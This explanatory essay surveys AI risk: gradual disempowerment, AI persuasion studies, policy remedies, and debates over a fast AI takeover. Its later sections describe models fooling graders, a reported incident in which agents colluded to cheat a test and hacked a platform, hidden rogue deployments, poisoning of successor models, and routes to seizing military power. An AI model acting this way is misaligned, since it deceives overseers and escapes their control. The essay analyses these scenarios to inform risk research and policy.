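Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk also involves slow damage, but it ends with institutions breaking down. Jedlička summarises the causes of the damage as a "perfect storm" of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

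For instance, voice-cloning scams and fake videos might make people distrust calls from their bank and the news. Suppose a cyberattack then cuts the power for a week. Many people ignore the official instructions because they assume these are fake too, banks cannot tell customers from impostors, and food deliveries are disrupted as well. A society with more trust and better backups would have recovered from the same attack.

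Gradual disempowerment could happen while institutions work better than ever and output rises every year, if those institutions serve people less and less. In the accumulative scenario, institutions get worse at their jobs, so different measures would help. Backup power and spare cash protect a society against a shock, but they don't help workers whose labor is no longer needed. A country could have both problems if it handed its power grid and payments to AI systems that ran them efficiently but left no one able to repair them.

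### Resistance and its limits

Jedlička objects that gradual accounts leave out resistance, and bases this objection on several social mechanisms. One is that people respond to what they believe is happening, sometimes before it happens. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to. Similarly, fear of AI could lead to strikes and bans before most jobs have gone, and whether AI actually caused a particular round of layoffs may make little difference to this reaction.

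The historical examples show that resistance is likely, but they are weaker evidence of whether it works. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička concedes that these revolts often had only a brief direct effect. He thinks today's workers may do better because many of those at risk are skilled professionals who can organise, and he points to creative workers who have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. He also imagines an opposing bloc of "AI loyalists", people whose income depends on the industry. Such a bloc would make gradual disempowerment easier.

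Jedlička expects the European Union, with its history of workers' rights and social security, to cushion job losses better than the United States. He also expects China's government to keep tighter control over how companies use AI. He therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. These differences are a good reason to expect the process to be uneven across countries. It is less clear whether the cautious countries could stay cautious, since they would have to compete with the others in trade and military strength.

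In the output example, if strikes and regulation cut the growth of AI-run output from 20% to 10% a year, parity comes after about 39 years instead of 18, but the human share still falls. To stop the decline, people would have to hold AI-run growth to 2% a year, the same rate as the human-run economy, or raise human-run growth to match AI-run growth.

Kulveit and colleagues do consider a revolt, but they assume that AI-equipped security forces could contain it. That might be true late in the process, but the argument is weaker for the early years, when governments would still depend on human police and soldiers, and many people would have lost their jobs but could still vote. The critique is most convincing about this period. The possibility of a revolt makes a quiet slide into dependence less likely, but it also adds a danger that gradual accounts play down. Jedlička uses the term "social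 singularity" for an upheaval that people's expectations of advanced AI cause before the technology arrives. A government that felt threatened by such an upheaval might automate its police sooner.

### Whether AI could talk people round

Resistance would be weaker if AI could persuade people not to resist. Experiments from 2026 give mixed evidence on whether it could, and on the broader claim that AI could come to steer culture.

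*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. AI moved their views 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and included four world champions. Among participants who were initially opposed, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up in favour, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

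In another of the experiments, AI also persuaded people to give more money than human persuaders did. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

AI seems to have won mainly through volume. It sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, whereas debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had spent eight hours training against it. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants were bad at noticing which persuaders got their facts wrong. This may be the most troubling finding for anyone worried about culture, since AI can produce an almost unlimited number of claims.

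But five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still larger than the human persuaders' effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. For eight weeks, they randomly gave 3,160 people either an ordinary chatbot or one that quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Some users of the ordinary chatbot also had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden persuasion shifted views by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably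 overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 fit this explanation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that when one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied, and 10–20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is about two or three of every thousand people the campaign targeted. Campaigns also spent at least $187 million on AI-made advertisements, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (NHPR, 2026). More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. The advertisements are weaker evidence than the text messages because many were deliberately absurd and none could reply to viewers. A Republican strategist told NHPR that by 2028 viewers will be unable to tell AI-made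 advertisements from others.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional methods but not dramatically so.

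A slow rivalry could make it easier to get people's attention. People who work, study and get their news through AI systems would spend hours a day with them, and no campaign would have to pay to reach them. The eight-week experiment suggests that regular contact alone does little to change people's minds, at least when the chatbot waits for one subject to come up. But Kulveit and colleagues worry about something broader than persuasion on one policy. They think AI could gradually take over the making and spreading of ideas, including the choice of which subjects come up at all. Testing that would take years and would have to cover AI companions and news feeds as well as arguments about policy.

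If AI does become a major influence on opinion, people may benefit before AIs do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build these systems can choose which positions their models promote. Even if every campaign had the same AI, a few developers could still sway the result.

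## What can be done during a slow rivalry

A plan for shutting down a dangerous AI does little in a slow rivalry, because no single system is attacking anyone. If a government decided that AI was making too many of its country's decisions and looked for something to switch off, it would find thousands of systems doing what their owners wanted, such as software that had shortened hospital waiting lists or made mortgages cheaper. Switching off one of them would hurt its users and change almost nothing else, while switching off all of them might leave hospitals unable to run.

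Ze Shen Chin's *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* explains why most of the response must come after companies deploy AI. Chin traces each risk from a hazard, through an event, to a harm. In a sudden loss of control, the hazard is a superintelligent AI, and the main remedy is to halt development in time. In a gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities. Few people want to remove that hazard, since the same capabilities make AI useful to them. This suggests that blocking general AI would be unpopular, but doesn't show that it would fail. Chin considers work on the models themselves necessary but insufficient.

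Action taken after AI systems are deployed can still come in time. Chin draws a parallel with the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded within half an hour. The switch to automated trading behind the crash took years, and regulators could have added safeguards at any time. The parallel is loose, since the market recovered and nobody lost any autonomy. In a slow rivalry, the chance to act would also shrink as people lost their bargaining power.

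### Why competitors automate together

Competition pushes firms to automate even when they would rather keep their staff. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model this pressure in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) and add that workers are also customers. A firm that automates keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the lost sales, because its former workers also buy less from its rivals.

Take two firms that each earn 10. Automating saves a firm 4, but it also destroys 6 in sales, and the two firms share that loss equally. Their model then gives these profits:

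| | B keeps its staff | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its staff** | A 10, B 10 | A 7, B 11 |
| **A automates** | A 11, B 7 | A 8, B 8 |

Whatever B does, A earns 1 more by automating. The same is true for B, so both automate and earn 8 each, when they could have earned 10 each if neither had automated. Foresight doesn't prevent this, since both firms can already see the whole table. Nor does a promise to hold back, because each firm would gain 1 by breaking it.

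The government can change the outcome by taxing each firm 3 for automating, which is what its automation costs the other firm. A firm that automates alone then gets 8 instead of the 10 it would get by keeping its staff. If its rival automates, it gets 5 by automating too and 7 by not, so both firms keep their staff. The tax still allows automation that is worth its cost. If automating saved 7, both firms would pay the tax and automate, and each would end up with 11 if the government refunded the tax equally.

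With N firms and a total sales loss of ℓ, a tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) charges each firm for the harm it does to its rivals. The tax rises with the number of firms. A monopolist would owe nothing because it already bears the whole loss.

A profit tax or a basic income doesn't change a firm's choice to automate. A 50% tax on profits halves every number in the table, so automating is still more profitable. A basic income gives everyone the same amount of money, so it raises every number equally. Worker share ownership and retraining narrow the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly, but in the model they don't usually close it.

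Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas judge each policy only by its effect on lost sales, so their ranking leaves out the political influence that workers lose. The loss of influence may well arise in a similar way, since a firm that replaces its workers weakens a union that other workers also rely on and pays nothing for the harm. But nobody knows how large a tax would have to be to cover that harm.

A binding rule is simpler than a tax. If the law forbids both firms from automating a decision and fines them more than 1 for doing so, neither gains by breaking it. But the rule also blocks the automation that saves 7. A ban therefore suits decisions where the harm is hard to price, such as whether police may shoot.

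States have no government above them to tax or fine them, so they depend more on verification. Suppose the table shows yearly payoffs for two states that could each let AI command their air defences. They agree not to, but each will do so if it catches the other cheating. A cheating state gains 1 a year until its rival finds out and loses 2 a year afterwards. Over ten years, cheating leaves a state 17 worse off if it is caught after one year, but 1 better off if it is caught after seven. Inspectors who find violations quickly can therefore make the agreement worth keeping.

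This assumes that the other state can catch up. If a year's head start brought a lasting military advantage, even quick detection might not deter anyone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas raise a similar problem for firms, which cannot easily see how much their rivals automate, or undo that automation afterwards. A tax authority is in a better position because it can demand payroll and purchasing records.

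*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, not a prediction, includes a binding deal in which states cap the growth of computing power, let countries trade permits, and use the proceeds to pay citizens a dividend. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its writers put the chance of something like this happening at 5–20%.

### Measuring and limiting AI influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest four lines of work: measuring human influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening human influence, and designing systems that stay aligned with people as a whole.

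A statistics office could require large employers and public bodies to report each year how many hiring or lending decisions AI made and how often a person overruled it. If the share overruled fell from 10% to 0.1% within five years, the drop would warn legislators while they could still respond. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recommends this kind of long-term tracking for armed forces, where people could lose control too subtly for anyone to notice in time.

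A low rate of overruling, however, could mean either that the AI has become very good or that the staff have stopped checking. An auditor could test whether the staff are still checking by inserting some wrong recommendations and counting how many they catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, by adding pictures of weapons to X-ray scans.

Counting human decisions can also mislead when people work in teams with AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how chatbots affect their users' judgement, predicts that people will compete with such teams before they compete with AI alone. These teams might win because they are efficient, even if the AI gradually draws the human members away from their own values. Official figures would still show a human making each decision.

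Competition could undermine measurement fairly easily. Employers could pay someone to sign whatever the AI proposes, and a government afraid of losing investment might accept this. Even perfect figures would not change what a firm gains by automating.

Limits on the use of AI would change this. For instance, a law could require a social worker to write down their own decision about taking a child into care before seeing the AI's recommendation. The social worker would stay in practice, and the family would have someone to hold responsible. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, argues in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* that such "strategic friction" can draw attention to problems people would otherwise miss.

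Friction also slows work and raises costs, so any competitor that avoids it gains an advantage. A country could keep this kind of limit in its family courts for decades, because they do not compete with foreign courts for customers. An exporter would find the limit much harder to keep, and an army would find it harder still if its enemy's weapons reacted in milliseconds. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation, which could help the exporter at home but not against untaxed rivals abroad.

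### Strengthening human influence

Another approach is to give people better tools for defending their interests, such as the AI delegates Kulveit and colleagues suggest, which would speak for people faithfully. A government could, for example, pay for every trade union and tenants' association to have an AI adviser that is not controlled by the companies they negotiate with. The adviser could read a 900-page bill overnight, find the clause that weakens members' rights and draft an amendment. This would address the conflict of interest in relying on AI companies for advice about how to regulate them.

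*The blind spot in AI distribution debates*, a forum post, goes further, proposing that everyone have access to AI, computing power and perhaps eventually robots. It argues that people with a good income could still be unable to start or build anything without permission from a few dominant firms.

Competition threatens this approach in two ways. First, a large company can afford far more computing power than a tenants' association, so its advisers may be better. Second, competition pushes groups to give the delegate more freedom. An association that consults its members for a month before each reply will fall behind one whose AI answers at once, and if it keeps skipping consultation to keep up, its members will no longer decide much.

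### Aligning whole systems

The last of the four proposals is the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues want to know how a whole society of companies, ministries and AI systems could stay aligned with the people in it, when aligning one AI with its owner is already difficult.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) offers one concrete component, an AI whose goal is to increase people's power to achieve their own goals. The AI adds up this power across people and over time in a way that favours a fair distribution, and pursues the total "softly", without pushing it to the extreme. According to the paper, such a system would probably follow instructions, respect social norms, remove obstacles and then get out of the way. It might also teach people skills, since a skilled person can achieve more.

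But the paper does not investigate people's ability to influence one another's power, which is most of politics. An AI could make everyone better at reaching private goals while they lost their say over the government. Companies would also have little reason to buy such an AI if a rival product increased their profits. A law could require it, though inspectors would need a way to confirm a system's goal.

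In Bales's terms, even a system that served humanity well might leave people comfortable and disenfranchised. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI industry regard giving control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. She objects that it is hard to see where most of humanity would get to consent.

### Payments, shares and votes

Income support is the most popular answer to automation, and there may be plenty of money for it. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) calculates that AI about five to six times as productive as existing automation could fund a basic income worth 11% of GDP, without new taxes or new jobs. But whoever controls that money would still need a reason to pay it out.

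Suppose a basic income costs a government 20% of its revenue. While people do most of the work, cutting the payment could set off a strike that costs 50% of revenue, so the government keeps paying. Once machines do the work, the same strike costs only 1%, so the government would gain by cutting the payment. The payment then depends on the government's goodwill, even though the law and the amount are the same. Now suppose citizens can stop machines that bring in 30% of revenue. Cutting their income would again cost more than it saved, even though nobody needed their labour.

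A government could also use the payments to control individual people. *Automation and political power*, another forum post, points out that anyone with no other income is vulnerable to a threat to reduce their payments.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, think this worry may be too fatalistic. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do people's work.) Rich countries already make large payments to elderly and disabled people, although employers place little value on their labour. *Universal basic income in an AGI future* gives a less encouraging example, the American cuts to foreign health programmes. Some of the money came back, but according to the post, HIV programmes still get only about 30% of their earlier funding.

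American pensioners and HIV patients abroad differ in political power. The pensioners vote, have legal entitlements and have working relatives who expect to grow old themselves. The patients have no vote in American elections. These examples suggest that people who aren't economically useful can keep their payments if they have political rights, but they don't show that those rights would survive if hardly anyone were economically useful.

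Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control citizens get over capital, meaning the machines and companies that produce income. Owning capital becomes more important as wages shrink, and in a model by the economist Restrepo, labour's share of GDP falls towards zero. The last column below lists what a hostile government would have to do to take the income away.

| Arrangement | What a citizen has | How a government could take it |
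|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A promised payment | Cut the budget |
| State wealth fund | Dividends from assets the state owns | Divert the dividends |
| Personal shares | Legal ownership, dividends and usually a shareholder's vote | Confiscate private property |
| Personal shares with an off switch | A physical means of stopping some machines | Confiscate the property and disable the switches |

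Personal shares are also more secure than a basic income when countries compete for companies. If an AI company moves abroad to avoid tax, the country it leaves may lose the revenue for a basic income, but shareholders are still entitled to their dividends.

An off switch controlled by citizens is the closest replacement for a strike. *Automation and political power* proposes putting a security chip in each automated machine, so that it runs only while it receives a coded authorisation. Citizens could withdraw their consent, and the machine would stop if the share still consenting fell below a threshold such as 75%. Just over a quarter of the population could then halt a factory, but the same threshold might make a power station too easy to shut down. Whoever counted the withdrawals would have great power, and a government could secretly build machines without the chip. Trammell and Ho acknowledge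 the immense risks of doing this badly and include the idea mainly to show what strong control would mean.

Recent political proposals are more modest. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders released the text of a bill that would tax AI companies and create a state fund to pay dividends and support housing (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). OpenAI has proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI's paper leaves open how to finance it.

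In *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, Hill and Menke examine a plan from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for six large companies to give the American government 5% of their shares, worth about $800 billion. Selling a tenth of the shares each year would raise about $1.4 trillion over a decade, or roughly $400 a year for each American, but would leave the fund empty. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose returns now contribute more to the national budget than oil does. An $800 billion permanent fund paying out 4% a year would initially give each person less than $100 a year, so it would have to be many times larger to replace wages.

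These funds could also weaken the limits on AI. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that AI companies may want the state as a shareholder partly to protect themselves from regulation. A government whose voters lived on AI dividends would hesitate to pass any rule that reduced those dividends. Spreading the fund across many industries and countries would reduce this conflict of interest.

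Ownership cannot replace political rights, because a share is worth little if no court will enforce it. Votes are also weaker when voters depend on the government for food and rent. A country would therefore do best to establish both while officials still need citizens' cooperation. For example, it could put the shares in citizens' names and require a referendum before anyone could reduce them.

### Could AI leave people more capable?

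Many economists would expect a better outcome than gradual disempowerment, since earlier automation eventually led to new jobs, often at higher wages. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that their result reverses if displaced workers move to better-paid jobs. Automation would then create customers, and firms would automate too slowly. They mention building data centres and power supplies as a possible source of such jobs. They also note that displaced workers have typically suffered large, lasting income losses, so the reversal is only a hope for now.

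The best evidence that AI can make people more capable comes from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed more than 5,000 support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average, and the least experienced improved most. Some of the improvement lasted when outages made the assistant unavailable, so the agents had apparently learned from it. This suggests that using AI doesn't always erode people's skills, at least when AI makes suggestions and a person still handles the conversation.

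However, greater skill did not make support workers' jobs secure. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the software company Salesforce later replaced 4,000 support workers with AI agents. An assistant that teaches a worker to do a job well can be replaced by a system that does the job alone, and the worker's new skills then give them no bargaining power.

AI might also help people organise. A reader's comment on *Automation and political power* argues that AI could make resistance much easier to coordinate while AI still has to work with humans. It could, for example, translate between workers in twenty countries and draft their demands, though employers and governments would have the same tools and usually more computing power. Jedlička follows the historian Alex Roland in saying that technology creates an option and people decide whether to take it.

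## How a fast takeover could happen, and what stands in its way

A fast takeover would leave people days to months to respond, whereas a slow rivalry gives them years to vote, strike and change the law. The debate about a fast takeover is therefore mostly about whether AI systems could get into a position to attempt one. They would have to go through four stages: acquiring goals that conflict with their developers', gaining influence over the development of later AIs, becoming far more capable than the people overseeing them, and turning that lead into hard power, meaning control over physical force such as armies, police and weapons.

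Christiano, whose 2019 essay described gradual routes, now worries about a much quicker one. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that if developers don't slow down, there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year. He put the risk of takeover over the same period closer to 10% than to 1%. These are personal judgements, and in lectures reproduced by Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he says nobody could get a number from a model or a comparable past event.

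### The first three stages

Conflicting goals can arise because companies train models by rewarding work that a grader approves, and a model can win approval by fooling the grader. Christiano and Wiblin describe models that cheat and lie for higher scores and sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. The goal of getting high scores could favour a takeover, since a model that controlled the grading could set its own score, and controlling the company would let it stop people from taking the grading back.

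An AI that had captured its own grading might not go on to take over. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) lists several better outcomes. For example, the AI might collect its reward and lose interest in further control, or the risks might deter it from ever trying to take over.

Those risks depend on how likely a takeover attempt is to succeed. Suppose an AI would gain 100 by taking over, 0 by trying and failing, and 40 by continuing to cooperate. An attempt is then worth making only if its chance of success is above 40%. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* argues that the classic case for worrying about takeover depends heavily on AIs being able to take over very easily, by many different paths. If taking over is hard, an AI has more reason to cooperate, so obstacles at the last stage could prevent an attempt from starting.

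Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned AIs could "poison" the development of their successors. To do so, the misaligned AIs would need access to the training process and would have to keep it without anyone noticing. Staff might catch them, or the tampering might not work. Developers can't reliably give a model the goals they want, and a misaligned AI might have the same trouble.

AIs would become far more capable than their overseers only if the research feedback loop kept accelerating, and nobody knows whether it would. People could also halt the loop, or use AI systems they trust to supervise the stronger ones. But Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem, and they expect people to lose the expertise needed to spot problems as AIs take over more of the research.

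### One AI in a box, or many inside a company

In the 2010s, people who worried about AI takeover often pictured a "brain in a box", and some thought the AI might win with technology that nobody else understood. In the Astral Codex Ten blog post *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, Scott Alexander complains that some sceptics still argue against this picture, although companies have since put AI to work throughout the economy.

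In the newer takeover scenario, many copies of the strongest models already write an AI company's code and run its experiments. They don't need to escape, because the company has the chips they would want. Ajeya Cotra, who studies loss-of-control risks at METR, makes this point in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*. She thinks frontier models are in the best place in the world for grabbing power. The company also couldn't switch off all the models without stopping much of its own work.

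Copies of one model may also conspire more reliably than people. Human plotters grow up separately and think differently, so one may object or inform on the others. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast argues that copies of the same model with similar instructions are likely to make the same choice. This similarity also helps defenders, since what they learn from catching one copy probably applies to the rest.

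### Cotra's argument from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each assigned its own task, worked together to cheat on a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the process. Cotra, who helped investigate the incident, argued in August that it makes a takeover from inside an AI company more plausible.

She considers it one of the most comforting facts about the incident that the agents hardly thought about humans, but she doubts this will last. The agents had read a research paper and concluded that an automated grader would check their work, so they put great effort into fooling the grader. She thinks they would probably have put similar effort into fooling people if the paper had described human reviewers. The same models advise users on their relationships, so they evidently know a good deal about how people think.

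A more capable group of agents could start extra copies that no employee knows about, which researchers call a rogue deployment. If 1,000 such copies established themselves while the company was training new models every few weeks, they could try to recruit each new model or tamper with its training data. Each generation would then be better at hiding the others. Staff might notice strange errors, but ordinary agents make strange errors all the time. Cotra's team relied on an OpenAI model to read the agents' records, and she says it had no protection against that model lying.

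As the company handed over more work, the hidden group could gain control of its operations and future models. Cotra, quoted in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026), adds that governments and militaries may by then depend fully on these systems, which would make it possible to seize hard power.

She says on the Dwarkesh Podcast that agents may already be able to set up a lasting, hidden rogue deployment, and that if they can't, they quite likely will be able to within six months unless security improves dramatically. She gives no such date for the seizure of power. She is unsure when AI research will speed up sharply, but she thinks a hidden group of agents could wait. A slower pace would give people more chances to find the group, though she doesn't think they necessarily would.

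The incident is good evidence that agents can acquire a goal nobody intended and secretly cooperate to pursue it, but much weaker evidence about the later stages of a takeover. Christiano and Wiblin say it followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt, except that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* goes further and argues that there is little evidence the agents acted of their own volition. Cotra's argument doesn't depend on volition in any deep sense, because a program that hides copies of itself is hard to remove whatever caused the behaviour. But it does assume that agents have aims beyond a test score, or that seizing power is a good way for them to protect the score. The incident can't show how likely either is.

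### Steckler's objection

A takeover here means a literal defeat. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* describes AIs that could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, even if the whole world fought them together. Jake Steckler, who has commanded a US Army company, thinks people underestimate how hard that would be. He takes escaped and hacking AI agents seriously but doubts they are early signs of AI overthrowing governments by force.

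Steckler sees three ways an AI could gain hard power, and it could combine them. It could take over weapons that armies already have, most likely drones and other systems that the armies had put under AI control. It could build its own arsenal, in automated factories or by persuading people to make the weapons. Or it could get armies to stand down by threatening, blackmailing or persuading their leaders, or by controlling something as dangerous as the American nuclear arsenal.

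Existing weapons would be hard to take over because people operate most of them, guard them and keep them off the internet. The United States has more than 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, and thousands of aircraft and tanks. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of equipment, including attack helicopters and reconnaissance drones. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones would be little easier to take over, since people pilot most of them and crews have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

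The army would therefore have to replace much of its equipment before an AI could seize it, and some of the replacements exist only in theory. Armies are also slow to change. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete. The Defense Department used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019.

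Building a new arsenal would take time too. In *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Kaveh (2026) accepts that superintelligence is possible but objects that takeover scenarios treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough program can hack. Kaveh argues that moving enough material to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack undetected. As an illustration, a million robots that doubled their number every year would outnumber humans after about 13 years, or a little over three years if they doubled every three months. Robots could win a war without outnumbering everyone, but factories on this scale would be hard to hide for even a few months.

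Steckler argues that a takeover needs many unlikely events to happen together, though he doesn't claim that any single obstacle is insurmountable. He also argues that removing the physical obstacles would take years, during which people would become more alert to the danger. He worries that dramatic takeover stories put off the officials whose help is needed. He would rather work on nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in armed forces, because many of the solutions would also reduce the risk of a takeover.

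### Would governments hand over control?

An AI would not have to capture an army built for humans if governments rebuilt their armies around AI. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post doesn't mention Steckler, but it answers this kind of objection. In its longest scenario, a misaligned AI behaves well and waits. Its developers see some worrying signs and spend six extra weeks on alignment, then release it anyway because they don't want to lose to China. Over the following years, drones replace soldiers and robots replace factory workers. By the time the AI turns on people, it already runs the army and the economy.

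Cotra also expects that countries will eventually need AI generals and AI-controlled drone armies to stay competitive. *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* (2026) argues that this change has begun, with military AI models taking control of enormous drone forces, and that armies that insist on keeping old equipment will suffer for it. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told Rodriguez in an 80,000 Hours interview that armies don't necessarily want to take humans out of the loop but that competition may push them to. The interview also raises the possibility of a "flash war", in which machines escalate a conflict too quickly for people to control.

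AI has already entered military planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base that had an AI system draw up possible courses of action. Planning software is easier to introduce than new aircraft, so an army could come to rely on AI for its decisions while people still flew its helicopters. The crews could refuse an order, but they would need to know that something was wrong with it.

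In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports Christiano's argument that an AI could recruit human allies and make it unclear who was doing what. If a government tried to shut the AI down, people in the street might be unable to tell whether the trouble came from the AI, from the government abusing AI or from a technology company. Physical obstacles do little to block this route, since the AI wouldn't need to physically interfere with any helicopters if their crews couldn't agree on whose orders to follow.

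Military competition makes an eventual handover quite believable, but not necessarily a fast one. Alexander allows that the robot army may not arrive until the 2030s or, for sceptics, some later decade. Ukraine went from relatively few small drones in early 2022 to more than a million a year by 2024, so an army at war can change its weapons much faster than the cavalry did. But people still pilot most of those drones, as Steckler would point out. The most likely course may be a handover over several years, followed by a seizure within days, which is close to Christiano's "bang".

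Fear of a coup could also slow the handover. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that a small group could seize power with AI systems loyal only to a leader, or secretly loyal to someone else. Generals and legislators who don't care about misalignment might still object to an army that one person could command alone.

A handover could also end without a winner. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, a fictional scenario published by Marine Corps University, an American AI insists that only it can stop China's AI, and in May 2030 it assumes total control of US defence systems. The Chinese AI responds within 12 hours. The two destroy each other and nearly all advanced technology, leaving the survivors in seventeenth-century conditions.

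### Multiplying the odds

Steckler gives no numbers for his compounding argument. As an illustration, if a takeover needs five independent steps and each has a 50% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. That figure changes a lot if success at one step affects the chance of success at the next. In the table below, the first step always has a 50% chance.

| Effect of each success | Chance of each later step | Chance of all five |
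|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| Makes the next step easier | 80% | 20% |
| Makes the next step much easier | 90% | 33% |
| Alerts people | 30% | 0.4% |

The steps can also succeed or fail for the same reason. Suppose AI is equally likely to become so capable that each step has a 90% chance of success or to remain so weak that each has only a 10% chance. Each step, taken separately, still has a 50% chance, but all five succeed about 30% of the time, because if one works, they probably all do.

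Steckler assumes that the obstacles stay largely separate and that time helps the defenders. Cotra assumes that success at one step makes the next easier, since a hidden foothold helps agents recruit the next model, which then helps hide the foothold. Each may be right about different steps. Control of an AI company would probably make it easier to influence later models, but it would be much less help in seizing a guarded helicopter that isn't connected to any network.

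Suppose the first step has a 50% chance, the next three have 90% each, and the last step, seizing hard power, has 5%. The chance of all five is about 2%. If armies automate and the chance of the last step rises to 50%, the chance of all five rises to about 18%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between Cotra and Steckler is about how far and how soon governments will automate their armed forces.

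Even a small chance of takeover adds up if AI systems can keep trying. Astral Codex Ten points out that people would have to stop every attempt, possibly for centuries, because an AI would need to win only once. At a constant 3% a year, the chance of at least one takeover in 20 years is about 46%. The yearly chance would probably change, though, falling if people learned from failed attempts and rising if they kept handing over their armies to AI systems.

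### Would a few months' lead be enough?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to override all others. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* takes the term from Bostrom and applies it to an AI that humans can no longer stop from doing what it wants.

Current leads in AI are short. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast estimates that public models are about six months behind the companies' internal ones, since Anthropic was already using its Fable model internally in February 2026. The best open models trail the best public ones by some months, so they may be about a year behind the strongest internal systems. Cotra expects that in a couple of years, many of the alarming things frontier models can do today will be commonplace among open models. But she doubts that open models could keep frontier models in check, because the frontier models will be much more capable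 by then.

Whether a lead in AI is decisive depends on how quickly its holder can turn it into power. Suppose a company, or a misaligned AI inside it, is six months ahead. If it could cripple its rivals' computer networks in six weeks, it would finish before they caught up. If it needed a drone army that took three years to build, its rivals would reach its present level of AI two and a half years before the army was ready. Faster AI research would make a six-month lead a bigger advantage, but mines and factories would not speed up nearly as much as the research.

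A short lead could therefore matter most in cyberspace, which is also Chan and colleagues' example of a modest lead becoming decisive. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, is more cautious, calling the advantage of moving first "significant but perishable" in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. A country that repairs its own software before others attack it is much safer, but its rivals can later repair theirs.

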